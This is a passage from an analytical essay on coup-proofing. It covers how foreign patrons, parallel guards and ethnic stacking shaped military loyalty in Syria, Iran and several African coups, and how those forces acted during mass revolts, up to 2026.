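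Training and defence agreements seem to have opposite effects, although many agreements include training. The earlier example based on Gassebner and colleagues' formula helps to explain why. In it, officers whose present situation was worth 1 attempted a coup when the chance of success was 60 per cent, which made the attempt worth 2, but not when the chance was 50 per cent. Training that raised their chance from 50 to 60 per cent would therefore lead to a coup, unless an agreement also raised the value of their present situation to, say, 3. Short courses for a few ambitious officers may mostly raise their chance of success, while long-term cooperation that benefits the whole army may mostly improve officers' present situation.

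Trenkov-Wermuth and Noyes point out that officers from favoured or well-trained units led the recent coups in Mali, Burkina Faso, Guinea and Niger, and the attempt in Benin. Foreign partners want such units because they fight insurgents well, but the rest of the army falls behind them. American aid to Benin was limited, so it can hardly have been the main cause of the attempt there. *Security Force Assistance, Social Networks, Coups, and the Re-Ordering of Power Relations* counts sixteen coup attempts in Africa from 2020 to 2024, nine of them successful, and argues more cautiously that extensive foreign assistance can shift power from civilians to soldiers without directly causing a coup. Seymour and McLauchlin note that in Chad, foreign training of elite forces may have protected the government.

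### Whose coups do foreigners stop?

Most of these studies record whether a country had foreign troops, agreements or aid, but not whether the patron wanted its ruler to stay. The individual cases suggest that the patron's wishes often decide whether the ruler survives. When South Vietnam's generals overthrew Ngo Dinh Diem in November 1963, the roughly 16,000 American military personnel in the country did nothing to protect him, because the American government had let the generals know that it would not try to stop them. In the coup in Oman and the removal of Bokassa, the patron actively took part.

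Officers who know this will try to find out the patron's wishes before they act. Foreign protection may thus discourage coups by officers hostile to the patron while encouraging those who expect its approval. The patron may also decide to replace the ruler itself.

A hypothetical example shows how the balance can change. Suppose a ruler without foreign help has a 4 per cent chance each year of falling to a coup. If a patron would oppose three in four coups and defeat 80 per cent of those it opposed, that chance falls to 1.6 per cent. Adding a 1 per cent yearly chance that the patron itself removes him brings his total risk to about 2.6 per cent, so he is still safer with the patron. But if the patron would oppose only one in four coups, his total risk is about 4.2 per cent, and he would be safer without it.

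The record suggests that foreign forces stop coups their patron opposes, provided that they can act quickly and the ruler is still free. There is little evidence that they protect a ruler whom the patron no longer wants. Bahrain's foreign recruits have no patron that could abandon the ruler, but they would probably serve any member of the royal family who paid them. Mercenary companies are only partly independent of patrons. Denard had interests of his own, yet he lost the Comoros when France and South Africa turned against him.

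Rulers can reduce their dependence on a foreign patron by using two, as Touadéra has done, or by keeping a capable guard of their own. In Benin the president's guard held out long enough for Nigeria to decide whether to help. A ruler without such a guard might be captured before his allies decide.

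## How coup-proofed forces behave in mass revolts

To survive a coup, a ruler mostly needs soldiers to do nothing. If the tank battalions outside the capital stay in their barracks, a presidential guard and some informers may be enough. But in a mass revolt the police soon run out of men, and the ruler needs soldiers who will go out and shoot. Passive soldiers are then nearly as dangerous to him as plotters. Foreign guards are usually too few to replace soldiers who refuse to act, as in Mali.

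### Greitens's coercive dilemma

Greitens argues in *Dictators and their Secret Police* that coups and popular unrest require opposite kinds of security force. To guard against a coup, a ruler needs fragmented and exclusive forces, meaning rival agencies that recruit from a narrow part of society. Controlling popular unrest takes one coordinated apparatus with recruits and informers from every part of society. Greitens calls this choice the coercive dilemma. A ruler can't optimize for both threats, so he builds for whichever looks worse when he takes power.

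The way a ruler organises the security services affects how much violence they use, partly because it affects what they learn in advance. Suppose students in a provincial town plan a march. A unified service with informers at the university hears about it and arrests three organisers the night before, and few people notice. If several agencies compete, one may know about the students and another about their friends among the bus drivers, but neither tells the other. If all the agents come from a distant ruling minority, the students will be careful around them. The government may then learn of the march only when a crowd fills the square, and it has to give way or use force without knowing who the organisers are.

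Agents who compete for the ruler's favour also gain by showing zeal, and agents from a narrow group have fewer ties to the people they are beating. Greitens therefore expects coup-proofed forces to be more violent. She expects rulers who mainly fear their population to kill fewer people, because they rely on surveillance and early arrests.

Greitens tests the argument mainly on Taiwan, the Philippines and South Korea, and more briefly on Iraq, East Germany and Chile. East Germany had one security officer or informant for every 67 inhabitants. The figure for Saddam Hussein's Iraq is one for every 5,090. That would be only about 3,300 officers and informants in a country of 17 million, so the figure probably leaves out most of the guards and informers who watched Iraq's military officers. Chile's military government replaced its competing services with a single coordinated agency in 1977, and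 violence was lower in the later years of its rule than in the first ones. That fits the argument, but the junta had the most opponents to remove just after its coup, so killings might have fallen anyway.

In *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 26* (Feaver, Brooks and colleagues, 2019), Risa Brooks doubts that rulers have only two choices. Hosni Mubarak avoided a coup in Egypt for three decades by striking a bargain with a unified military, and communist governments in Eastern Europe used party supervision and professional armies with clear lines of command. Greitens could answer that these rulers had less reason to fear a coup, but Brooks replies that this may be because their methods worked. A ruler's level of fear would then be partly a result of the methods it is supposed to explain.

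Joseph Wright, another reviewer, notes that almost all of Greitens's cases moved peacefully to democracy, although most dictatorships since 1945 have not. The Arab uprisings of 2011 include some examples of the violent endings that her cases lack.

### Six armies in 2011

Large crowds demanded a change of regime in six Arab countries within a few months. The protests began peacefully and drew on similar grievances, but the armies responded very differently:

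| Country | Main precautions against a coup | What the armed forces did | What happened to the ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tunisia | Small, poorly equipped army; much larger police | The army did not defend the president | Zine al-Abidine Ben Ali fled in January 2011 |
| Egypt | Business privileges for officers; large interior ministry forces | The army let the protests continue, then took power | Hosni Mubarak left office in February 2011 |
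| Libya | Neglected army; well-armed brigades under the ruler's sons | Many eastern units defected, while the sons' brigades fought | Rebels killed Muammar Gaddafi in October 2011 |
| Yemen | Rival forces under the president's relatives and tribesmen | One large division changed sides, while the son's guard stayed loyal | Ali Abdullah Saleh gave up office in a negotiated deal |
| Syria | Alawite officers; parallel forces; rival secret services | Elite units fought, while many individual soldiers deserted | Bashar al-Asad stayed in power until December 2024 |
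| Bahrain | Sunni forces with many foreign recruits | They crushed the protests after Saudi troops arrived | The king stayed in power |

Bou Nassif's *Endgames* traces these differences to how each ruler had prevented coups. If a ruler relies on a shared sect or tribe, officers of every rank have reason to defend him against outsiders. If he pays only the generals, their subordinates have little to lose from his fall, and the generals cannot be sure of being obeyed if they order them to fire. If he favours the police, the officers have a common rival, and the whole army is likely to abandon him. If he sets officers against each other, the army splits because they don't trust each other enough to agree on a course.

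On this account, Tunisia's officers had no reason to rescue a president who had underfunded the army in favor of the police. Egypt's generals had grown rich, but the captains and conscripts facing the crowds had not. In Syria and Bahrain, soldiers from one religious community faced crowds drawn largely from another. The political scientist Michael Makara similarly argued in 2013 that communal ties would keep soldiers loyal in an uprising, while payments and rival institutions would encourage defection.

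Greitens argues that no single design is best against both coups and mass revolts. Bou Nassif disagrees, noting that Arab rulers built their forces against coups, which had long been the greater danger, yet some of those forces also worked against crowds in 2011. Ethnic stacking relies on fear of revenge, which works against both threats. The two positions are closer than they first appear, because a design can work against both threats without being the best against both. Syria's forces did fight, but they used so much indiscriminate violence that a protest movement grew into a civil war.

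Springborg, in *Arab Militaries*, puts more weight on institutions. Tunisia and Egypt had the most institutionalised armies of the republics in revolt, and their officers had professional interests separate from the president's. The armies of Libya, Syria and Yemen were closer to extensions of the ruler's family, with sons, brothers and cousins in the key commands. Officers in more institutionalised armies have less reason to fight for the ruler, according to Paine's account of defection.

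Yemen is hard to reconcile with any explanation of military loyalty based on family or tribe. General Ali Mohsen al-Ahmar, who took his division over to the protesters in March 2011, came from President Saleh's own tribe and had been his closest military ally for decades. But Saleh had been preparing his son, who commanded the rival Republican Guard, to succeed him, and Ali Mohsen had more to fear from that succession than from a change of regime.

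Researchers also disagree about the facts these theories have to explain. Bou Nassif says Libya's army splintered, while Springborg says it remained largely loyal despite widespread defections. Brooks treats Egypt's forces as undivided, but Springborg counts its Republican Guard and interior ministry forces as counterweights to the army. With six cases, reclassifying even one changes the pattern. Each of these rulers also used several methods at once, which makes it easy to credit whichever one fits the outcome.

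An army can change how it responds to mass protests while the method of coup-proofing stays the same, so the method can't explain the change. Egypt's army would not fire on crowds to save Mubarak in 2011. In August 2013, after General Abd al-Fattah al-Sisi had overthrown an elected president, the army backed the police as they killed hundreds of protesters in Cairo. Largely the same officers were now defending their own government, and the protesters came from the Muslim Brotherhood, which many of the officers regarded as an enemy.

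A simpler explanation for most of these events is that soldiers were willing to shoot when they expected to suffer if the protesters took power, and reluctant otherwise. Ethnic stacking creates that expectation more reliably than money does. But protesters also influence it through what they demand and whom they promise to spare.

### Syria under both Asads

#### From repeated coups to a family regime

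Syrian officers overthrew three governments in 1949 and kept staging coups for two decades. Alawites reached the top of the army partly by accident. The French colonial forces had recruited heavily among minorities, and a military career was one of the few ways out of poverty for families in the Alawite mountains. Sunni officers then removed one another in successive coups, which opened posts above the Alawites. After the Baath Party seized power in 1963, Alawite officers in the party filled many of the vacancies with relatives and neighbours.

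Syria's Alawite leaders did not stay united. When Hafez al-Asad, the defence minister, took power in November 1970, he imprisoned Salah Jadid, a fellow Alawite who had been the country's most powerful man. Asad therefore knew that the next plot could come from his own community.

Alawites were too few to fill an army large enough to face Israel, as Quinlivan calculated, so Asad conscripted Sunnis and put trusted Alawites in command of the units that mattered most. His brother Rifaat led the Defence Companies, an armoured force near Damascus. Other Alawites led the Special Forces, the Republican Guard and the Third Armoured Division. Four main intelligence agencies watched the army, the population and each other. Asad kept a Sunni, Mustafa Tlass, as defence minister for decades, but Tlass did not control these forces.

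Syria's coup-proofed forces faced a large revolt in February 1982, when Islamist fighters took over much of the city of Hama. The Defence Companies, the Special Forces and other units retook it in about three weeks, destroying whole districts. Estimates of the dead range from several thousand to 40,000. Forces designed to stop a coup could evidently also crush a revolt, at least in one city.

#### The standoff of 1984

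In November 1983 Hafez al-Asad fell seriously ill. Several senior generals began to treat Rifaat as his successor, and early in 1984 the Defence Companies deployed around the capital. By then Hafez had recovered enough to give orders. The Special Forces, the Republican Guard and the Third Division took up positions against Rifaat's men, and for some weeks tanks under Alawite commanders faced each other in and around Damascus.

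Rifaat backed down without a battle. Hafez made him one of three vice-presidents, a post with no real power, and then sent him abroad. The government cut back the Defence Companies, and much of what remained became the Fourth Armoured Division.

Both sides in this dispute had ties of kinship and sect, so those ties could not have settled it. The other commanders had no obligation to Rifaat and would have lost their independence if he had won. Hafez survived because he had separated the people he trusted from the rest and had also divided the most trusted among separate forces. The arrangement also depended on the other commanders preferring the ruler to the challenger. If Hafez had died that winter, the same forces might have fought a war over the succession.

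#### Revolt and rescue after 2011

Hafez's son Bashar inherited the system in 2000. In March 2011 security men in the southern city of Daraa brutally mistreated several teenagers who had written slogans against the regime. Brooks notes that their treatment helped set off an uprising that not even the first protesters had foreseen. Greitens expects such brutality from divided, exclusive services, which suggests that coup-proofing can help cause revolts as well as make them harder to put down. It can't be the only cause, since Tunisia and Egypt had uprisings without Syria's sectarian security forces.

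According to Springborg, Bashar al-Asad typically left units with mainly Sunni conscripts on garrison duty and relied on elite Alawite brigades, the air force and Alawite gangs known as the shabiha. He could therefore use only part of his army. Tens of thousands of soldiers deserted, but they left alone or in small groups, and no entire division changed sides as Ali Mohsen's did in Yemen. A Sunni colonel who wanted to bring his brigade over would have needed help from officers he did not trust, while several security agencies watched him.

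The loyal units were too small to hold the country. Iran sent advisers and money, helped build local militias, and brought in fighters from Iraq and Afghanistan. Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement that Iran supports, joined the war openly in 2013. In July 2015 Asad admitted publicly that the army was short of men and had to give up some areas to defend others. Russian aircraft began bombing his opponents that September, and by the end of 2016 his side had retaken all of Aleppo, Syria's second city.

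By 2020, Asad's regime depended on two foreign governments for air power, fuel and much of its infantry. He still looked secure, and in a book published that year, Bou Nassif cited him as a ruler who had survived a civil war.

#### The collapse of 2024

On 27 November 2024 rebels led by Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, an Islamist group based in Syria's north-west, began an offensive towards Aleppo. They held most of the city within three days. Hama fell on 5 December, and on 8 December rebels entered Damascus as Asad fled to Russia. Some units fought near Hama, but most of the army left its positions, and many soldiers changed into civilian clothes and went home.

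Low pay is one obvious cause. After years of inflation, an ordinary soldier's monthly wage was worth a few tens of dollars at most. Asad ordered a 50 per cent rise for career soldiers on 4 December, after Aleppo had fallen. Conscription made matters worse, because the army had kept some men for many years beyond their normal term. Officers also took bribes to let soldiers stay at home, which left units short of men, and commanders in Damascus could not know how many would be at their posts when the rebels arrived. Elite formations, including the Fourth Division, made money from checkpoints and smuggling.

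All of this had been true for years, but Asad's allies had only recently become less able to help him. Russia had been fighting a full-scale war in Ukraine since 2022 and had few aircraft to spare. Israel had killed Hezbollah's leader and many of its commanders in autumn 2024. Iran had lost senior officers in Syria to Israeli strikes, and it withdrew many of its people as the rebels advanced. These allies had also done much of the Syrian army's planning, so the army lost some of that help along with their troops.

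Comparing 2015 with 2024 helps to separate these causes. The army was close to defeat both times. In 2015 its patrons sent more help and the regime survived, but in 2024 they did not and the regime fell. The loss of their help therefore best explains why the regime fell when it did. It does not explain why the army gave up with so little fighting. Nine more years of poverty and theft explain that better. The comparison is imperfect because the rebels of 2024 were also more disciplined and had better drones than those of 2015.

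A soldier's choice between fighting and going home shows how these causes combine. Let *q* be the soldier's estimate of the chance that the regime will survive, *w* the value of having stayed with a regime that survives, −*d* the value of having stayed with one that falls, and *e* the value of leaving now. The soldier stays if *qw* − (1 − *q*)*d* is greater than *e*, which means that

*q* > (*d* + *e*) / (*w* + *d*).

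Suppose *d* is 10 in both periods. In 2012 an Alawite officer has good pay and prospects, so *w* is 5. He expects rebels to take revenge on his family if he leaves, so *e* is −6. He stays as long as he thinks the regime has more than a 27 per cent chance of surviving. By 2024 his pay is nearly worthless and the rebels promise to spare soldiers who lay down their arms. If *w* is now 1 and *e* is −1, he stays only if he puts the regime's chances above 82 per cent. An officer who put them at 60 per cent would have stayed in 2012 and left in 2024.

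These values are invented, but they show how an army can hold together through years of bad news and then collapse in days. Each garrison that leaves lowers everyone else's estimate of *q*. Soldiers were guessing what the others would do, just as officers do during a coup, and they learned the answer when Aleppo fell.

The rebels' promises reduced the fear the regime had relied on, though that fear had some basis. In March 2025, after attacks by armed Asad loyalists, fighters allied with the new government, along with others, killed well over a thousand people in the coastal region, most of them Alawite civilians. Alawite officers had good reason to dread defeat in 2024, yet most of them did not fight. Fear of revenge keeps soldiers fighting only while they think fighting might prevent it. The war had also already killed many of the community's young men, which is consistent with Quinlivan's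 warning about using a trusted minority at the front.

### Iran's Revolutionary Guards

Iran's parallel military is much larger than Syria's and does not depend on a foreign patron. The clerics who took power in 1979 distrusted the army they inherited from the Shah and founded the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps to protect the revolution. The Guard has ground, naval and missile forces and its own intelligence service. It also runs the Basij, a volunteer militia with members in neighbourhoods, workplaces and universities. CIVICUS's *Iran* describes the Guard as an economic empire with a direct stake in the regime's survival.

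#### The killings of January 2026

On 28 December 2025 merchants in Tehran closed their shops over inflation and the falling currency. The protests soon turned against the regime and spread to all 31 provinces. The UK Home Office's *Iran* (2026) calls them the largest wave since 1979 and puts their peak on 8 January. That evening the government cut off the internet and telephones, and the next day the country's security council reportedly ordered its forces to crack down "without any restraint".

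The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2026) says police special forces, the Guard, armed Basij and plainclothes agents deployed together. Witnesses in and around Tehran saw them fire into crowds with shotguns, rifles and heavy machine guns. The commander of the police special forces said the police had used no firearms against protesters. The government put the dead at 3,117, including members of the security forces. A human rights organisation that the mission considers credible counted more than 7,000, and other estimates from mid-January ranged from 12,000 to 20,000. The killing ended the protests, and the Home Office found only one recorded protest between 14 and 28 January.

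The forces held together while they did this. *Is Iran at a Tipping Point?*, published that January by the British defence institute RUSI, found few credible signs of high-level defections. It also found little evidence that the authorities had to rely heavily on the Guard's elite units, as they might have if other units were refusing orders. The regular army, which the Guard exists partly to balance, publicly backed the government, which it had not done during earlier street protests. Iranian leaders had presented the protesters as agents of Israel and the United States, and American threats to intervene probably made that easier for soldiers to believe.

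One Guard member told The Media Line through an intermediary that he had stopped going to work on 8 January and that, although he had expected a harsh crackdown, the level of violence shocked him. A single indirect account cannot show how common this was, but his case resembles Syria in 2011, where unhappy soldiers left individually while their units stayed.

#### The Guard after Khamenei's death

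On 28 February 2026, American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and dozens of other senior figures, including the commander of the Revolutionary Guard. The intensive bombing lasted until a ceasefire on 8 April, according to NPR's *After 6 months of war, Iran's battered regime remains entrenched*. The Guard neither split nor took power openly, and in March the clerical assembly that chooses the supreme leader picked Khamenei's son Mojtaba.

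The assembly may not have chosen freely. According to *The Militant Republic of Iran* (Sleiman 2026), four current or former Guard figures reportedly pressured its members, in some cases threatening them and their families. One of the four was Ahmad Vahidi, whom the elder Khamenei had made the Guard's deputy commander during the protests. In August Mojtaba Khamenei confirmed Vahidi as the Guard's commander and put another of the four, Hossein Taeb, in charge of the Basij. He also put Mohsen Rezaei, who led the Guard in the 1980s and 1990s, in charge of the national security council.

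Mojtaba Khamenei, the new supreme leader, has not appeared in public since the strikes, even in a recording. Azizi (2026) writes in *Tehran Games* that Rezaei in effect represents him on matters of war and peace. Azizi also thinks that Khamenei is consolidating power, so the appointments may mean that he commands the Guard through old allies, but they may also mean that the Guard's veterans govern in his name. Outsiders can hardly tell which, because both would produce the same decrees. In either case, the Guard protected the regime as a whole more clearly than it protected any leader's freedom to decide.

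Iran does not fit neatly into either of Greitens's two types. Its armed forces have separate chains of command, as expected in a coup-proofed state, but the Basij also reaches into ordinary neighbourhoods, as controlling a population requires. In January's crackdown, the government resorted to mass killing after crowds had formed, which suggests that the Basij's local presence gave too little warning or that nobody acted on it in time. Taeb's appointment looks like an attempt to correct this. He ran the Guard's intelligence service for nearly 13 years, and an analyst quoted in *6 months in, Iran's leaders are defying the U.S.* (Keath and Rising, 2026) expects him to try to stop unrest before it appears.

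Keath and Rising saw no sign of new protests by the end of August, although basic goods had become harder to afford. Fear after January, nightly rallies by government supporters and the war could all explain the lack of protests. The Guard has shown that it will kill for the regime and can survive the loss of its commanders. A new revolt would be a harder test if it came after months of an American naval blockade that limits oil exports, because the Guard might then struggle to pay its men.

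### Loyalty, or only an inability to act together?

For thirteen years, soldiers in Syria's regular army obeyed under supervision, deserted one by one when they could, and seldom mutinied in whole units. Soldiers would be expected to behave this way if coup-proofing only kept them from acting together. If it had made them loyal, they would have fought for the ruler even when they could safely leave. The elite units seemed loyal for most of that time, but most of them left too in December 2024.

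Iran and Bahrain provide better evidence that some soldiers are willing to defend the regime, because passive obedience does not explain firing into crowds for two nights. These soldiers are probably willing because of what they expect to lose under the opposition. Exiled opposition leader Reza Pahlavi has promised that Guard members and police who took no part in the repression could keep serving. His promise offers little to those who fired in January, so the killings may have tied the Guard more closely to the regime than salaries did.

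Keeping officers apart can also prevent them from removing the ruler when that is the regime's last chance of survival. Egypt's generals acted together to remove Mubarak. They kept their army and their businesses, and before long they controlled the government. In the last days of November 2024, Syria's generals had as much reason to replace Asad with someone who could bargain with the rebels, but none of them is known to have tried.

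## Coups and mutinies by the guards themselves

A ruler who keeps his army officers from acting together still needs one force that can act quickly as a unit to defend him against a coup. The commander of that force knows the ruler's routine and has armed men near him. In Guinea in 2021, and in Niger and Gabon in 2023, the officers who removed the president led units he had counted on to keep him in power.

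### Guinea, 2021

In 2018, President Alpha Condé picked Mamady Doumbouya, a former French legionnaire, to create and command a special forces group, officially to fight terrorism. The group had only about 300 men, according to Africa Confidential. Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, describes them as staunch defenders of Condé's government. They put down a mutiny in the town of Kindia in October 2020 and may have helped suppress protests against his third term.

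By 2021 the special forces' growing power worried senior officials. In June Condé decreed a new Rapid Intervention Battalion to counterbalance them, and rumours spread that Doumbouya was under arrest. The defence minister, Mohamed Diané, arranged to move the special forces out of central Conakry to a provincial base. Crisis Group suggests that Doumbouya may have staged the coup to protect himself. A diplomat told AFP that the dismissal of a senior special forces commander had triggered the coup, but AFP could not confirm this.

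On 5 September the special forces attacked the palace. About a dozen American Green Berets had been training some 100 of Doumbouya's soldiers since July, and *U.S. Forces Were Training the Guinean Soldiers* describes how the trainees left to join the coup. Morocco World News (2021) reported heavy gunfire as the presidential guard fought back, but the attackers captured Condé.

The defence ministry announced that the attack had failed, while the soldiers declared on state television that they had arrested the president (Mwananchi's *Guinean special forces arrest President Alpha Condé*). Officers elsewhere could believe either the ministry or the photograph, and the rest of the army did not intervene. The special forces were Condé's first counterweight to the army, and he had threatened them with a second, a new battalion that could not yet fight. It was three months old at most and seems to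 have played no part.

### Niger, 2023

President Mahamadou Issoufou of Niger built up his presidential guard to prevent military takeovers, and Abdourahamane Tchiani commanded it from 2011. According to GhanaWeb (2023), investigators linked Tchiani to a 2015 plot against Issoufou, but in 2018 a court cleared him and Issoufou promoted him to general. In March 2021, two days before Mohamed Bazoum succeeded Issoufou, the guard defeated an attempted coup by other soldiers.

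President Mohamed Bazoum of Niger reduced the presidential guard from 2,000 men to about 700, and several reports say he planned to force its commander, General Abdourahamane Tchiani, into retirement within days (ADF Magazine, *Niger Coup Underscores Dangers of Presidential Guards*, 2023). On 26 July 2023 the guard detained Bazoum in his residence.

The army first threatened to attack the guard. The next day its chief of staff, Abdou Sidikou Issa, announced that the army supported Bazoum's removal. Army commanders said they wanted to avoid a deadly fight between the forces, and an assault might also have killed the president. Several senior officers from outside the guard then took posts in the junta. ISS's *Africa's three waves of coups* calls this sequence typical, because guards are close enough to the president to overthrow him first and seek the army's support afterwards.

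### Gabon, 2019 and 2023

Gabon's guard dates from France's rescue of Léon M'ba in 1964. French intelligence officers stayed to protect his palace, and one of them, Robert Maloubier, recruited French policemen, marksmen and bodyguard trainers to build an elite force (RANE, *The Devious Art of Securing Influence in Africa*, 2016). The force, later renamed the Republican Guard, also protected Omar Bongo and his son Ali.

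In January 2019, while President Ali Bongo of Gabon was in Morocco recovering from a stroke, a lieutenant in the Republican Guard named Kelly Ondo Obiang seized the state radio station with a few soldiers. He called for an uprising, but hardly anyone responded. Gendarmes stopped the attempt, as Mehrl and Choulis mention, and it was over within hours. Even with the radio station, a lieutenant with so few men could not persuade the army that he had already won, and he could not capture a president who was abroad.

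Brice Oligui Nguema, the guard's commander and reportedly a cousin of the president, led the successful coup in 2023. On 30 August, soon after election officials declared that Ali Bongo had won another term, officers from several forces appeared on television to annul the vote. The guard was already holding Bongo at home. No other force resisted, and probably none could have, since the guard was the strongest unit in the capital. Leadership, a Nigerian newspaper, called this and the coup in Niger a new and less violent model, in which a president's most trusted allies overthrow him.

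It is less clear what Oligui stood to lose than in the Guinea and Niger coups, because there is no good evidence that Bongo meant to dismiss him. But Bongo had been in poor health since his stroke, and his wife and his son Noureddin had gained influence. The new rulers arrested Noureddin at once. Like Ali Mohsen in Yemen, Oligui may have feared the president's heirs more than the president. He may also have been unwilling to order his men to fire on crowds to defend a disputed election result, or he may simply have seen a chance to take power.

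The difference in rank between the two Gabonese plotters fits a wider pattern. In *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021) examined 477 military coups and attempts from 1950 to 2017 and found that top-ranking officers were much more likely to succeed than those in the lower and middle ranks.

### Burkina Faso, 2015

Burkina Faso's guard, the Regiment of Presidential Security, was a force of about 1,300 men that served President Blaise Compaoré until a popular uprising drove him out in October 2014. On 14 September 2015 an official commission recommended disbanding it. Two days later its soldiers burst into a cabinet meeting and seized the interim president and prime minister. Gilbert Diendéré, Compaoré's longtime security chief, declared himself head of state.

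This time the rest of the army did not accept the result. Crowds protested in several towns, and within days troops from provincial garrisons marched on the capital. The interim president returned to office on 23 September. When some of the guard refused to disarm, the army shelled their camp, and they surrendered. The takeover had lasted about a week, close to the minimum that Powell and Thyne require to count a coup as successful.

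Resentment probably made the soldiers more willing to march. ISS's *Are civil-military relations spurring recent coups in West Africa?* notes that presidential guards are often much better equipped than the regular forces, which do most of the fighting. But Niger's army had similar reasons for resentment in 2023 and did not attack the guard. In Burkina Faso, however, the guard was defending the remains of a government that a mass uprising had already rejected, so officers who opposed the guard could expect support from the public and other garrisons.

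Disbanding the guard did not make later presidents safe. In October 2016 at least 30 of its former members plotted to attack the presidential residence, a barracks and a prison. In 2022 officers from counterterrorism units overthrew two governments in eight months.

### Threatening a commander who is already at the door

Condé, Bazoum and the interim government in Burkina Faso had all recently moved against the force that turned on them. Ahmed Abdallah was likewise preparing to break up Bob Denard's guard in the Comoros in 1989. Harkness makes a similar argument about officers who expect to lose their positions, but the guard officers in these cases were much closer to the ruler.

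Closeness to the ruler greatly improves a plotter's chances. Matthews (2025) collected data on what happened to the ruler in 387 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017. With other characteristics held at typical values, attempts succeeded about 84 per cent of the time when the plotters captured the ruler and 25 per cent when they did not. Some of this gap must exist because strong conspiracies are better at both capturing rulers and taking power.

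Under the formula from Gassebner and colleagues, if a successful coup is worth 10 to the plotters and a failed one −10, an attempt is worth about −5 to officers who cannot reach the president and nearly 7 to officers who already hold him. A guard commander therefore has to value his present position very highly to stay loyal, and he loses that reason for loyalty when he learns he is about to be removed.

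Reverse causation is possible here too. Bazoum may have wanted to retire Tchiani because he suspected him, in which case the planned dismissal could have determined when the coup happened more than why. Rulers can also dismiss powerful commanders safely if they prepare for it. Hafez al-Asad had other forces in position before he sidelined his brother, and the Saudi authorities detained Mutaib as soon as he lost the National Guard. Bazoum apparently let word of his plan spread while Tchiani's men still guarded his house. In Sudduth's model of purges, officers tolerate a future loss of power only if they are already too weak to strike, and Tchiani was still strong enough to do so.

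### Sudan's Rapid Support Forces

Sudan's president Omar al-Bashir created a counterweight that grew far beyond a palace guard. In 2013 his government organised the Janjaweed, Arab militias that had fought rebels in Darfur, into the Rapid Support Forces (RSF) under Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti. The intelligence service controlled the RSF at first, and a 2017 law put it under the president's command. Bashir reportedly nicknamed Hemedti "my protector". But Hemedti had his own income from gold mines and from sending fighters to the war in Yemen, so Bashir could not control him through his pay.

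In April 2019, after months of protest had threatened the regime, Hemedti joined the army's generals in removing Bashir. In October 2021 he and the army chief, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, overthrew the civilian-led government that had followed. Neither coup could easily have succeeded without both men's agreement.

They then fell out over whose force would survive. An agreement with civilian politicians in December 2022 provided for merging the RSF into the army. The army wanted the merger done in about two years, while Hemedti wanted ten. Fighting began in Khartoum on 15 April 2023, and each side accused the other of starting it. The war has driven more than 12 million people from their homes. The army retook the capital in March 2025, and the RSF captured el-Fasher, the army's last stronghold in Darfur, that October.

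By common estimates, the RSF had about 100,000 men before the war and the army perhaps twice as many. The effective number of forces was therefore 1.8, close to the level at which Böhmelt and Pilster found the fewest coup attempts. Sudan had two successful coups and a civil war at roughly that level. One country cannot refute an average, but Sudan shows that the measure leaves out relations between commanders. Two evenly matched forces can block each other's coups only while their commanders disagree, and if the disagreement turns violent, neither can win quickly. De Bruin's warning that counterbalancing makes escalation to civil war more likely applies especially strongly here.

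### Wagner's march toward Moscow

Yevgeny Prigozhin's Wagner company gave Vladimir Putin an army outside the defence ministry, though he did not use it as a bodyguard. It sent men recruited from prisons into some of the bloodiest battles of the war in Ukraine. On 10 June 2023 the ministry ordered all volunteer formations like Wagner to sign contracts with it by 1 July, which would have ended Prigozhin's independence. He refused, and Putin sided with the ministry.

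On the night of 23 June Prigozhin accused the ministry of bombing his camps. By morning his men had occupied the headquarters of Russia's Southern Military District in Rostov-on-Don without a battle, and a column was driving north. His fighters shot down several military aircraft and, by his account, came within about 200 kilometres of Moscow. He then accepted a deal negotiated by the president of Belarus and ordered the column back.

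Prigozhin said he wanted to remove the defence minister and the chief of the general staff, not Putin. If that was his aim, this was a mutiny by Powell and Thyne's definition, not a coup attempt. Hardly any regular units joined him, but few on the ground tried to stop him, as Singh's account of coups would predict. Their passivity nearly let a few thousand men reach the capital, but it also left Prigozhin without allies when he got close. Within weeks Putin responded by strengthening another counterweight, approving heavy weapons for the National Guard, which answers to him and not to the defence ministry.

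### The takeovers of 2025 and 2026

The most recent coups and attempts in Africa came from a wider range of units:

| Date and country | Force that acted | What other forces did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, Madagascar | CAPSAT, an army personnel and administration unit | Accepted its authority | The president fled, and CAPSAT's colonel took power |
| November 2025, Guinea-Bissau | Senior officers, among them the head of the president's military office | Offered no known serious resistance | A general became head of state |
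| December 2025, Benin | Special forces | The guard and other troops fought, with foreign help | Failed within hours |
| August 2026, Niger | Soldiers from the front against the jihadists | The guard and other troops fought, with Russian help | Failed within about a day |

In Madagascar, the CAPSAT military unit joined large street protests and then announced that all orders to the armed forces would come from its headquarters. DW reports that the unit had also mutinied in 2009, during the uprising that first brought President Andry Rajoelina to power. He therefore knew it could turn against a president, but he had no force that would fight it once crowds filled the capital.

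The 2025 takeover in Guinea-Bissau, just before election results were due, may not have been a genuine coup. The officer who announced it, Denis N'Canha, headed the presidency's military office, according to Al Bawaba's *Guinea-Bissau military seizes power three days after elections, detains president* (2025). ADF Magazine reports that the opposition candidate, Fernando Dias, accused President Umaro Sissoco Embaló of staging it with his own guard because Embaló had lost. The analyst Beverly Ochieng, quoted in IntelliNews' *Who orchestrated*, also doubted that the coup was genuine because the officers seemed to be Embaló's allies. If they were right, the guard did not betray him. But a president who asks soldiers to stage a coup cannot be sure that they will hand power back. The generals promised a one-year transition and were still in power a year later (allAfrica's *Guinée Bissau* (2026)).

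A mutiny tested Niger's guard again in 2026, when Tchiani was the ruler it protected. Shooting began around midnight on 28 August at Niamey's airport, which houses an air base and the local headquarters of Russia's Africa Corps. It then spread to the area around the palace. Ehigiator reported that state television went off the air for just over an hour. The guard held the palace, but the mutineers at the air base outnumbered the guardsmen sent to retake it. The mutineers held out until the Africa Corps, which has only 200 to 300 men in the country, intervened on the ground and from the air (ABC News' *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta* (2026)).

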